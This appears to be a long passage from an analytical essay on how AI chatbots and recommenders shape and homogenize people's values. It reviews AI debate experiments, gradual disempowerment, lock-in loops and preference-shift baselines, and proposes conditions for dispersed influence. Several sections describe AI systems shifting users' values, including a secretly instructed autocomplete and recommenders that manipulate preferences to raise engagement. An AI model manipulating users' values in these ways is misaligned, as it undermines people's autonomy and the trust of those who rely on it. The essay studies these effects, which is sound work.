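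The priest doesn't hear a daughter's conversations with the chatbot and so can't give her the other side. The daughter could ask the chatbot for it, or put the same question to a rival system, and some people surely do. If she doesn't, she hears only one side, even in a town full of disagreement. The chatbot is also available after the sermon, so its view can often be the last one she hears.

An obvious remedy is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of her. Researchers who study how people can supervise very capable AI have tried this on factual questions, comparing a debate between two systems with advice from one system that must argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

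Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consulting a single adviser. When the adviser argued for the truth, people who had been wrong switched to the right answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it argued for a falsehood, people who had been right gave up the right answer about half the time.

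Participants changed their answers in 24 to 28 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 35 to 38 per cent of sessions with the single adviser. So the two debaters' influences partly cancelled out, and the changes that remained were more often towards the truth. The benefit was clearest for people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after a debate than after the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

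In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. Their five human experiments had 507 participants in all. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after hearing from a single adviser.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate. Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50 per cent, and the debate group started below that. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief about the topic. A debate that only weakened that belief, without persuading them of anything, would have raised their score. The final scores are a safer comparison, and they differ by about nine points, close to Rahman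 and colleagues' ten. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But they give a *p*-value of 1.0 for that change, so the data offer no real evidence that it was more than chance.

Having an AI system listen to the debate for someone is less promising. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, copies in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than copies in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. A resident who sends her own assistant to hear both sides may therefore lose much of the expected benefit of competition.

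These experiments make it plausible that opposing AI systems can check each other, but the conditions were favourable. The questions had correct answers, the debaters were equally able copies of one model, and people read both sides together. None of this is true of a moral dispute, such as one about what a daughter owes her father. The most important experiment for values still seems to be missing. It would randomly assign people to hear one AI system on a moral question, two opposing systems in the same conversation, two on different days, or two of unequal ability, and would measure their views again months later. The framing research suggests that opposing messages would cancel less well in the last two groups, but nobody yet knows whether this is true of conversations with AI.

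### Which ideas survive

Over thirty years, the messages themselves change. Researchers who study cultural evolution divide this process into variation, transmission and selection. Variation occurs when a new version of an idea appears, such as when a neighbour first calls a care home "a rest for everybody". Transmission occurs when one person passes a version to another, and selection occurs when people copy some versions more than others.

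Selection can change which ideas a town holds without anyone exerting strong influence. Suppose 1 per cent of residents hold an idea that spreads 10 per cent better than its rival with each round of retelling. The ratio of its holders to everyone else grows by a tenth each round, and after about 48 rounds half the town holds it. The idea only has to be something people tend to repeat, whether or not it is true or good for anyone.

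For most of history, ideas could spread only through people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare. An idea needs people to remember it and pass it on, so an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to lose them. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that required celibacy, had to replace every member by conversion and have almost died out. The paper argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they could not run without people's work and participation.

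AI systems can now do some of this work, a development that Brinkmann and colleagues call "machine culture". Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI systems eventually write, pass on and respond to much of a society's culture, an idea could flourish without benefiting the people who live by it. Competition among many AI systems could bring this about, even if no single system dominated and no one intended the result.

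A small calculation, not taken from the paper, makes the challenge clearer. Suppose people are 20 per cent less likely to pass on an idea than its rival, because they have seen it go badly for their neighbours. AI systems are 10 per cent more likely to pass it on, perhaps because it makes for brief answers that users like. If *m* is the share of copying that goes through machines, the idea's net advantage is

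0.10*m* − 0.20(1 − *m*) = 0.30*m* − 0.20

When people do all the copying, the idea is at a 20 per cent disadvantage and dies out. When machines do half the copying, it still loses 5 per cent a round. It breaks even when machines do two-thirds. When they do nine-tenths, it gains 7 per cent a round and spreads from 1 per cent of the town to half in about 68 rounds. People judge the idea the same way in every case.

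The number of AI systems doesn't appear in the calculation. The harmful idea would spread at the same speed whether one company's model did all the machine copying or a thousand companies' models each did a tiny part, although every measure of shares would look excellent in the second case.

A defender of dispersion could reply that a thousand systems with the same preference are not independent, so influence was concentrated after all. This is partly right, because companies that compete for the same customers have a shared reason to lean the same way. But the priest, the scriptwriters and the newspaper also competed for one audience, which gave them a shared reason to avoid ideas that people had learned to dislike. If a common pressure is enough to make sources dependent, the old town had concentrated influence too, and the difference between the two towns is in what their sources had to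 do to succeed.

The experiments on persuasion suggest how competition might create a harmful pressure. If rival campaigns keep whichever AI systems shift the most opinions, they will tend to keep those that make the most claims, since claims persuaded people whether or not they were accurate. More competition would then strengthen this pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems.

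Still, *Gradual Disempowerment* is more an argument about the future than a finding, and one can doubt how well human hosts ever filtered ideas. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries because each family feared that nobody would marry a daughter with unbound feet. Everyone could see the harm, but no family could safely stop alone. The claim that culture was roughly compatible with human welfare therefore holds only if "roughly" allows for harms like this.

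AI companies need paying customers, so people still do some of the selecting. A daughter decides whether to keep her subscription, for example, although what keeps her subscribing may not be good for her. People have less say when a care company's AI system writes brochures that an insurer's AI system reads and scores. Nobody knows how much of a culture will consist of such exchanges, and text that only machines read can change people's values only if it reaches them indirectly, through recommendations or a model's training data.

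### Too few cultures

Kulveit and colleagues fear selection that no longer depends on people. Robin Hanson worries about nearly the opposite problem, because he thinks selection has become too weak. In his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), "drift" means change in shared norms that selection no longer corrects. This is narrower than the everyday meaning and closer to the one used in genetics.

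Hanson's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of cultural trait. Individuals can try out a new tool or recipe for themselves, so good ones spread quickly inside a culture. But a person who departs alone from a norm or status marker suffers for it whether or not the departure is wise, so selection can act on these traits only between whole cultures, as those with bad norms shrink or copy their neighbours. A few centuries ago, the world had a vast number of small peasant cultures living close to starvation, and those that made mistakes suffered severely from famine, disease and war. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, they are rich enough to survive their mistakes, and their elites increasingly share one outlook. Norms still change quickly, but there is little selection against harmful changes. Hanson's main example is fertility, which has fallen below replacement level in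 most rich countries.

Thirty years of argument in the town selected the views that won arguments there. To find out whether the town's new attitude to old people was a good one to live by, residents would need to compare their town with others that had done things differently. If every town has watched the same drama and adopted the same view, they can't make that comparison, and another thirty years of argument between the priest and the newspaper wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

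There are good reasons to resist parts of Hanson's argument. He judges a norm largely by whether it helps a culture persist, but a culture can persist while treating many of its members badly. Selection through war favours cultures that are good at war. It is also hard to show that the old process worked as well as he supposes, since few peasant villages left records of their norms and what became of them. But his point about levels of competition doesn't depend on any of this. Rivals within one culture cannot test a norm they all share, just as the town's quarrel about daughters and care homes never tested its assumption about sons.

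### What competition has to reward

The three bodies of work describe different effects of competition. In the framing experiments, it protects people when messages of similar strength reach the same person at about the same time. For Hanson, the competition that matters is between cultures, and competition among sources within a single culture can't replace it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could itself cause the damage once success stops depending on people. Hanson's remedy could even worsen their problem. If many distinct communities competed hard and each relied on AI systems to win, selection would be strong, but it might favour the communities that had handed the most over to machines.

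Dispersion therefore needs a further condition, that an idea's success should still depend on how it works out for the people who live by it. In the calculation, designers could meet this condition by keeping *m* low, so that most ideas still pass through people who can refuse them. Or they could change what machines favour, for instance by training an assistant on what users think of its advice a year later instead of how much they liked the conversation. The second option is probably more realistic, because *m* seems likely to rise whatever anyone decides.

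Hanson's argument also requires some communities to be separate enough to live by different norms, yet connected enough for outsiders to see the results. These aims conflict, because a television channel that shows one town how another lives also broadcasts the same dramas to both, which can make their norms more alike. A closed sect would preserve variety, but outsiders could not learn from it. A town with its own customs and regular visitors might achieve both aims.

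With this condition, dispersion no longer depends only on who influences whom. Someone also has to decide what counts as working out well, and people could reasonably disagree about that as much as they do about care homes. Asking the residents avoids imposing an answer on them, but it runs into the difficulty that Carroll and colleagues found with Bob, whose values the system had changed. If a chatbot has gradually persuaded a daughter to expect less of herself, she may sincerely report a year later that everything turned out well.

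## Whether AI is making people's values and expression more alike

A chatbot that persuades one daughter to expect less of herself may be persuading thousands of others at the same time. That could make people more alike, but "homogenization" can refer to at least four different changes, and a chatbot might cause some of them without the others:

| What becomes alike | What a researcher would measure | An example from the town |
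|---|---|---|
| Models' outputs | The variety of answers that AI systems give to the same request | Every assistant a resident tries suggests a care home |
| People's writing | The variety of texts that people produce | Letters to the council all have the same phrases and structure |
| The direction in which values change | The average change in what people consider important | Most residents come to give their own careers more weight |
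| The values themselves | How far people's values are from one another | Residents who used to disagree about elder care now hold nearly the same view |

Evidence that AI shifts people's average opinion is not evidence that it makes their opinions, the answers they receive or the phrases they use more alike. Suppose three people rate their approval of care homes at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100. If a chatbot raises every rating by 10, the average rises but their views are as far apart as before. If their ratings become 40, 50 and 60, the average stays the same but their views are much closer. Assistants could also give everyone the same answer without changing anyone's mind, and people could borrow the same phrases to defend opposite views.

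### Similar answers and similar writing

*Artificial Hivemind* found a good deal of similarity among models' answers but did not compare them with people's. Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, tested 22 AI models and 102 people on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. 刘 (2026) describes her study in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that summarises a feature in *Nature*. Taken singly, the models' ideas were more original than people's, but they were also more like one another. People who ask a model for an unusual idea may therefore all get much the same one.

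Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied the variety of factual claims that models make. They tested 27 language models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. For each topic they used 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay. This produced 1.7 million responses, which another model split into about 70 million separate claims. Software then grouped claims that implied one another, so two ways of stating the same fact counted as one.

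For each model and topic, Wright and colleagues calculated the Shannon effective number of distinct claims. A larger sample turns up more rare claims, so they reduced the samples until each covered about the same estimated proportion of the claims its model could produce. They did the same for the text of up to 40 top Google results on each topic.

Web search had an average effective number of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16 per cent less varied than search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the others. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5 as 18.7 per cent less varied than search, when in fact search was 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5.

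Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families, with Alibaba's Qwen as the exception, so the study doesn't support the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform. All the models were still less varied than search, and larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones. Letting a model look up web pages before it answered raised its effective number from about 940 to about 1,600 on average.

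Wright and colleagues compared what a whole population might see through each channel, but one person wouldn't read 40 web pages about K-pop. The variety seen by a population can differ from the variety seen by an individual, as it did for the websites that ChatGPT sent different households to. They also measured variety without measuring accuracy, so some of the additional claims on the web may be false. And claims about the Berlin Wall are a different kind of content from moral views, such as what a daughter owes her father.

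They also compared the models' claims about national topics in eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five of the countries, and matched the local articles significantly better for none. This may not be surprising, since the requests were in English, but it means the models passed on one account of a country's history much more than another.

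Yalda Daryani, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues at the University of Southern California reviewed research on whether AI models favour the same values. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, they conclude that AI systems often reflect the outlook of Western, high-income, educated, liberal men. On moral questions, the systems tend to emphasise individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. If so, a chatbot is more likely than a priest to treat a daughter's career as a good reason for choosing a care home for a parent. Much of this evidence concerns what models produce, not how people change, so the review's warning that cultures will lose their differences is still largely a prediction.

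The evidence about people's writing is more direct. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied people in India and the United States who wrote with an AI tool that suggested continuations of their sentences. 刘 reports that the tool made people's writing more alike within each country and made the Indian participants' phrasing sound more American. Descriptions of Diwali and other Indian traditions became bland and generic. The study is good evidence for the second kind of homogenization, but someone who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali may still celebrate it as before. The effect on values might come later, if children learn about the festival mainly from such sentences.

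The same article mentions an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific papers, which found that after ChatGPT's release, authors published more and their papers became more similar in content and style. Other things also changed in those years, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

Writing with AI can also change opinions. In another experiment that 刘 describes, researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favor or oppose social media. The tool influenced what people wrote, and it was still affecting their views when they were surveyed some weeks later. It is less obvious that an ordinary assistant, which has no instruction to push people in a chosen direction, would change what they value.

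### A common direction without convergence

*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment on that question with 200 American adults. Each participant advised three strangers, whose dilemmas came from Reddit and set their own interests against what other people needed or wanted. One had to decide whether to take a better job in another city. Another, aged 18, wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just signed a lease two hours away.

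After each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their individual ratings to measure how important each value was relative to the others, even for people who rated everything highly. They then calculated a "personal focus" score by adding the weights a person gave to openness to change and self-enhancement (such as achievement) and subtracting the weights given to conservation (such as respect for tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others).

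Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, with 50 assigned to each. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

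Compared with the fixed text, the conversations raised personal focus by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. The shifts ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (*d*), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th to 69th percentile. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Participants gave their own success more weight relative to everything else, but didn't report caring much less about others.

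After the third dilemma, the differences from the fixed-text group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was distinguishable from zero. The shift had clearly shrunk, but the paper's stated detection limits imply a margin of error of about a quarter of a point for each model, so half of the original shift could remain.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about the cause. The researchers suspect that the models' Western slant pulled people towards personal focus, but they did not test this by varying the slant. Participants who talked with a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text. Thinking longer about a stranger's job offer may itself lead people to take the stranger's ambitions more seriously.

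This is evidence for the third kind of homogenization, a common direction of change. To test for the fourth, the researchers treated each person's values as an arrow, whose direction shows which values the person puts above others and whose length shows how strongly. The directions did not detectably converge. By the third dilemma, however, the lengths varied less than in the fixed-text group, by 39 per cent of the original spread. Two participants could still rank career and duty in opposite orders, but they were more likely to do so with similar strength. Part of this difference arose because the lengths in the fixed-text group had become more varied.

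Participants' advice did not detectably converge either. The researchers mapped all the advice on the second dilemma by meaning. Which dilemma the advice addressed explained 81 per cent of the variation, and which model or fixed text the participant was given explained less than 1 per cent. Participants did borrow words and ideas from the model, but each borrowed from a different conversation.

With 50 people in a group, the study could have missed a modest convergence. For example, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a change in the spread of directions only if it was at least about 23 degrees. The results show that people can move the same way without becoming much more alike, but they don't rule out a slight convergence.

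The experiment took about half an hour and included one conversation, so it can't show how people who consult a chatbot every day would respond. If each shift faded completely before the next conversation, a daily user would lean towards personal focus for only a few minutes a day. If half of it remained, the shift would build up to twice its original size. Users might also get used to the chatbot and stop shifting.

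A temporary shift can also have lasting effects if someone makes a decision before it wears off. A daughter might discuss a care home with a chatbot and sign a contract with the home that evening. The contract would remain after the shift wore off, and she might come to approve of care homes because she had used one. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because its participants were advising strangers and the outcome didn't affect them.

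### How people and models learn from each other

Repeated use matters for another reason as well. Models learn from people who have learned from earlier models, so an effect too small to notice in one conversation could grow. The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on text that people have written and adjusts it to give answers that people prefer.
2. People consult the model, and some adopt its phrases or opinions.
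3. Those people write sermons, reviews and letters, and they rate the model's answers, partly on the basis of what they adopted.
4. The developer trains the next model on this new text and these ratings, as though they were fresh evidence of what people think.

At the fourth step, the developer counts some opinions twice. If the model suggested care homes to a hundred residents and forty of them now recommend care homes online, the next model's training data will contain forty more endorsements, although nobody has learned anything new about the homes. The residents make a similar mistake when they take the new model's recommendation of a care home as independent confirmation of their own view.

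Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use a mathematical model to show when this double counting becomes serious. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs or values has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. In the model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking new measurements, which contain random errors, and also consults the same AI system. The system combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People don't talk to one another, and they assume the system's estimate is independent of their own.

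Everyone combines estimates by Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to those that come with more confidence. Let *n* be the number of people. The system counts each person's confidence at a fraction *p* of its stated value, and each person counts the system's confidence at a fraction *q*. When people pass their confidence to the system, it adds up *n* contributions, each multiplied by *p*. When the system passes the total back, each person multiplies it by *q*. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the confidence that people started with by

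*n* × *p* × *q*

If this product is less than 1, the recycled confidence fades, new measurements continue to count, and people's estimates approach the true number. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds the confidence from new measurements, which grows only in proportion to their number. People end up certain of an estimate that no later measurement can correct. With 100 people, this happens when *p* and *q* are both greater than 0.1, so very little trust on each side is enough.

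The threshold is less alarming if the system averages people's confidence instead of adding it up. Then *p* is 1/*n*, the product is *q*, and lock-in requires people to trust the system more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger. The group's final estimate is also "false" only in the sense that it will almost certainly not be exactly right, and it could be close. It is a weighted average that depends mainly on the group's early measurements, and with many people the errors in those may largely cancel out.

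A dispute about values may have no correct answer, but a town's residents could still grow more certain of whatever they thought when the chatbot arrived, and stop responding to what they learn afterwards. If a scandal at the care home changed nobody's mind because every resident's assistant kept repeating the town's earlier approval, that would be lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played members of the public, with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where people debate their views. Another copy played an expert, who read all the opinions and sent everyone a summary. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and after 200 rounds had gathered into one tight cluster. This shows how lock-in could occur, but the set-up made it likely because all the agents were copies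 of one model, the instructions presented the expert as knowledgeable, and the agents had no other advisers, such as a neighbour or a priest.

Their third piece of evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions were released, and the drops lasted. Qiu and colleagues call this the first real-world evidence of such a loop, but they also found that variety sometimes increased over time, perhaps because people were learning to use the models for more things. The data fit the hypothesis but don't strongly support it, because a release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, and either could change the variety of messages. Some messages, such as requests for help with a spreadsheet, also reveal little about users' values.

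Having several models could weaken the loop. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this on a related problem, which is that models tend to deteriorate when they train on their own output. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. Each trained model then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

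The single model did best at first, because it was trained on the most text, but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over ten rounds, a group of four had the best average result, but with larger models, a group of 16 did. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with genuine text in every round helped, especially with the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models. Hodel and West suggest that text useless to the model that produced it can still help a model with different training.

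This is encouraging for dispersion, since models with different training partly corrected one another's errors. But dividing the text also gave each model less bad data to train on, which Hodel and West think accounts for some of the benefit. Their larger models had 350 million parameters, far smaller than their estimate for commercial systems. The main limitation is that predicting Wikipedia is a task with a right answer. The experiment shows that variety among models can preserve information, but it doesn't test whether that variety preserves differences in what people value.

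### When convergence is learning

Even clear evidence that people were becoming more alike would not show that anything had gone wrong, because people also converge when they learn. For example, if inspectors found that a town's care home was leaving patients unwashed, residents who had disagreed about the home would soon agree, and nobody would want to restore their earlier disagreement.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the same loss of variety can accompany success or failure. In it, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to study a problem, and the value of each decision depends on several others. Teams can experiment on their own, copy a more successful neighbour or ask an AI system. The system gives advice on ten of the decisions, and it tells every team to choose what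 the most successful team currently chooses.

This uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25 per cent on average. Teams that consulted the system in moderation still did better than teams without AI when the two sets of ten decisions had little to do with each other. When the two sets depended on each other more, the advice gave little or no benefit, and frequent use made results worse. What had worked for the best team did not suit the others. In some communities of teams with broad expertise, early gains turned into losses because everyone settled too soon on a mediocre approach.

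A version that tailored its advice to each team's other decisions helped in more situations and preserved more variety. But it was highly idealised, because it always identified the single change that would help a team most.

Elder care probably resembles the second kind of problem. Whether a father should move into a home depends on his daughter's shifts, the stairs in her house and whether her brother can be persuaded to help, so advice that suits most families may be wrong for hers. The comparison is limited, because Fazelpour and colleagues can use each approach's score in the simulation to tell productive convergence from harmful convergence, but there is no agreed way to score a town's attitude to its old people.

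It may still be possible to tell whether shared evidence or a shared source made people converge. The test, which is original to this report, is whether people would still converge if several independent sources, all with the same evidence, replaced the one they share.

A researcher could compile a file on elder care, with inspection reports, costs and the experiences of old people and carers, and give it to five advisers who do not know one another. In five towns, all residents would consult the same adviser, a different one for each town. In five other towns, the researcher would randomly assign each resident to one of the five advisers. The researcher would then compare how much residents' views varied before and after the consultations.

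| | Towns where everyone shares one adviser | Towns where residents have different advisers |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence causes the convergence** | Residents converge, and all the towns end up with similar views | Residents converge just as much, on the same views |
| **The adviser causes the convergence** | Residents converge, but each town ends up with its own adviser's view | Residents converge less |

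Suppose residents' ratings of care homes begin with a standard deviation of 20 points, and every resident moves halfway from her own rating to her adviser's. If all five advisers draw the same conclusion from the file, the standard deviation falls to 10 in every town. If the advisers' conclusions have a standard deviation of 12 points, it still falls to 10 in towns where everyone shares an adviser, but only to about 11.7 in towns where residents use different advisers. Sharing an adviser therefore accounts for about 12 per cent of the reduction in variance in the first group of towns. Those towns' average ratings would also differ, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, even though every town had the same evidence.

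*Deflecting the Value Compass* includes part of such a test, because it assigned people to three different models. All three groups moved in the same direction, so one company's quirks are an unlikely explanation. But the three models may share a slant, so that replacing one with another would change very little. The group that read the fixed text saw the main considerations without having a conversation, and it did not shift in the same way. This is some evidence that participants weren't simply learning, although the conversations may have raised considerations that the text left out.

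The test works only if the advisers are independent. If all five lean the same way for a shared reason, their influence will look like the effect of the evidence. Human advisers from places with different customs would be better than five commercial chatbots. The file is also a weakness because whoever compiles it decides what counts as evidence. If it never mentioned brothers, every town would ignore them. Passing the test would show only that a convergence did not depend on one source, since people can draw the same bad conclusion from the same evidence.

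### Pressures towards difference

The argument so far has assumed that people do nothing about becoming alike. 刘 is more optimistic, suggesting that culture resists too much sameness because people want to be distinctive. They especially dislike the idea that their writing might be mistaken for a machine's, and some now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. Similarly, a fashion loses its appeal to some people once everybody has adopted it.

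The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, whose views 刘 also reports, makes a historical case for optimism. During globalisation, some broad measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen, but new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. A new online subculture adds variety, but it doesn't replace a language that has died out or all that people could express in it.

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that some sameness could lead to more novelty later. When AI puts ideas from different fields into the same plain, standard form, people can understand and combine them more easily. An architect in Seoul, for instance, might adapt a support system from a Berlin design because both use the same conventions. Ghafouri expects variety to fall at first and then recover, but only if people select from and rework a model's output instead of simply accepting it. The paper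 offers a theory and predictions but no new data. Its main examples come from screenwriting, drug discovery, architecture and looking up information, and none is about a change in people's values.

People's wish to be distinctive probably protects their expression better than their values, because they can react against sameness only when they notice it. A resident who reads ten letters to the council that open with the same phrase will choose a different opening for hers, but may still make the same request. She is much less likely to notice a small change in how much she values her career. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, how much participants liked or trusted the model did not reliably predict how far their values moved, so their impressions of the conversation would not have helped them notice the change.

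Private conversations with AI make sameness harder to notice. When half a street copied one neighbor, everyone could see it, and anyone who disliked following the crowd could do something else. A woman who takes a chatbot's advice about her father can't see how many others have received the same advice, so she may think her decision is unusually personal. Researchers could tell some users how common their assistant's advice is before they decide, then test whether this makes them more willing to depart from it.

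## How dispersed influence could serve as a baseline for AI alignment

Telling a woman how many others received the same advice may help her decide about her father, but the assistant's developer still has to decide how much influence the assistant should have. Researchers have proposed baselines for this. The baselines usually compare a person's preferences with what they would have been under a different system, and they ignore how many other sources the person has.

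### Comparing a system with its replacement

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict how a recommender would change its users' tastes before its release. Their ideal of natural change was that of a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so they defined "natural preference shifts" as the changes that would happen if the system showed people items at random, which at least removes the system's own choices.

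In their model, a user's preferences are a list of numbers and so is each item. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to her. Suppose she picks an item from the system's suggestions at time *t*. Let *V*(*t*) be its value by her preferences at that moment, and *N*(*t*) its value by the preferences she would have had after seeing random items. Her distance from the natural course is the expected value of

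sum over time of [*V*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)]

A large distance means that the system has led her to like things she would not otherwise have cared for. To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise

*V*(*t*) + *I*(*t*) + *N*(*t*)

where *I*(*t*) is the item's value by her initial preferences. The three terms can have different weights, but the experiments gave them equal ones.

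With simulated users, a recommender that planned ahead and pursued only engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but the items users chose scored −1.09 by their natural preferences. The recommender with the extra terms scored 5.28 for engagement and 4.57 by natural preferences. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company selling advertising might not accept. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement. With real users, the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

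Randomly chosen items are not a neutral comparison either. If the cannery wrote two-thirds of the available articles on elder care, it would also have written about two-thirds of the randomly chosen ones, and its influence would count as natural. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, because random replies would not make a conversation.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer a more general version. They treat alignment as the problem of governing how a system changes people's preferences, and one of their proposals limits the size of the change. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Their limit compares the policy under test with a reference policy:

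gap(*t*) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time *t* under the two policies

The gaps over the whole period must total no more than a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ.

The formula limits how far a person can be from the reference course at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change. With δ at 3 points, someone could swing from 3 points below the reference to 3 points above it in a single step. The formula also uses expected preferences, so a system would pass if it had an even chance of pushing a woman 20 points towards care homes or 20 points away from them, because her expected position would not move.

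They leave open the choice of reference policy, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They also leave open how to treat many users who influence one another, the case that matters for a town. Both proposals require somebody to estimate a course of events that never happened and accept it as the standard.

### When a system can change the values it serves

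In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues showed why such a baseline cannot determine what a system should aim at. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of values the person could come to hold. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best by his original values, but always showing them is best by his later ones.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which scores a system's actions by a different choice of the person's values, and found faults in all eight. Judging all actions by the person's final values leaves the system free to change those values, though it may appeal to a designer who thinks people grow wiser. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

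Another objective is for the system to do what is best according to the values the person would have had without it. In a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life, and left to himself he never tries. According to the values he would have had without an AI assistant, the assistant's best action is to persuade him to become a poet. He then hates what he does all day, so the system has changed his values by pursuing an objective based on his natural ones.

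A stricter rule forbids any departure from the natural course, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves the system with nothing to do. The most cautious rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive answer exists, though they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

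A dispersion baseline should therefore not set a system's aim. It can limit how much the system influences people while it pursues some other aim, and it can give a designer a reason to trust some of a person's possible values more than others. If a recommender alone turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his new values deserve less weight as a guide because they came from one source. His starting values would also deserve less weight if he had acquired them in a sect that isolated him from everyone else. But if Bob changed his mind under many competing influences, dispersion gives no reason to favor either his earlier or his later values.

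### Four conditions

The baseline below is a new proposal, but each part extends an argument that someone else made. Influence on a population's values is dispersed if it meets these conditions:

1. *Share.* No source has an influence weight above a cap, and neither does any group of sources that move together.
2. *Independence.* The average correlation between sources' leans stays below a limit.
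3. *Opposition.* People who hear from a large source also hear from opposing sources that have comparable reach.
4. *Exit.* People can leave a source without losing much apart from the source itself.

The share condition adapts Jackson and Golub's limit on the largest influence weight. It is meant to stop any one outlook from supplying a large part of what everyone ends up thinking. A group includes sources with the same owner or underlying model. It should also include sources that lean the same way for a shared reason, even if their leans do not vary together.

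A separate condition for independence is needed because sources can be alike without forming an obvious group. Fifty newsletters might each resemble all the others a little, with an average correlation of 0.2. No cluster would stand out, but together they would be equivalent to fewer than five independent sources.

The criterion of opposition draws on Chong and Druckman's framing experiments, so opposing influences must reach the same people at about the same time and with similar force. A leaflet at the back of the church, for example, would not count as opposing a chatbot that a daughter consults every night.

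The exit condition extends the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay's point about users who cannot take their history to a rival assistant. Leaving can be hard for other reasons. A woman who quits the priest's congregation may lose half her friends, and an employee may have to use whichever assistant the cannery has bought. A large share is less worrying where leaving is easy, because people have some choice about staying.

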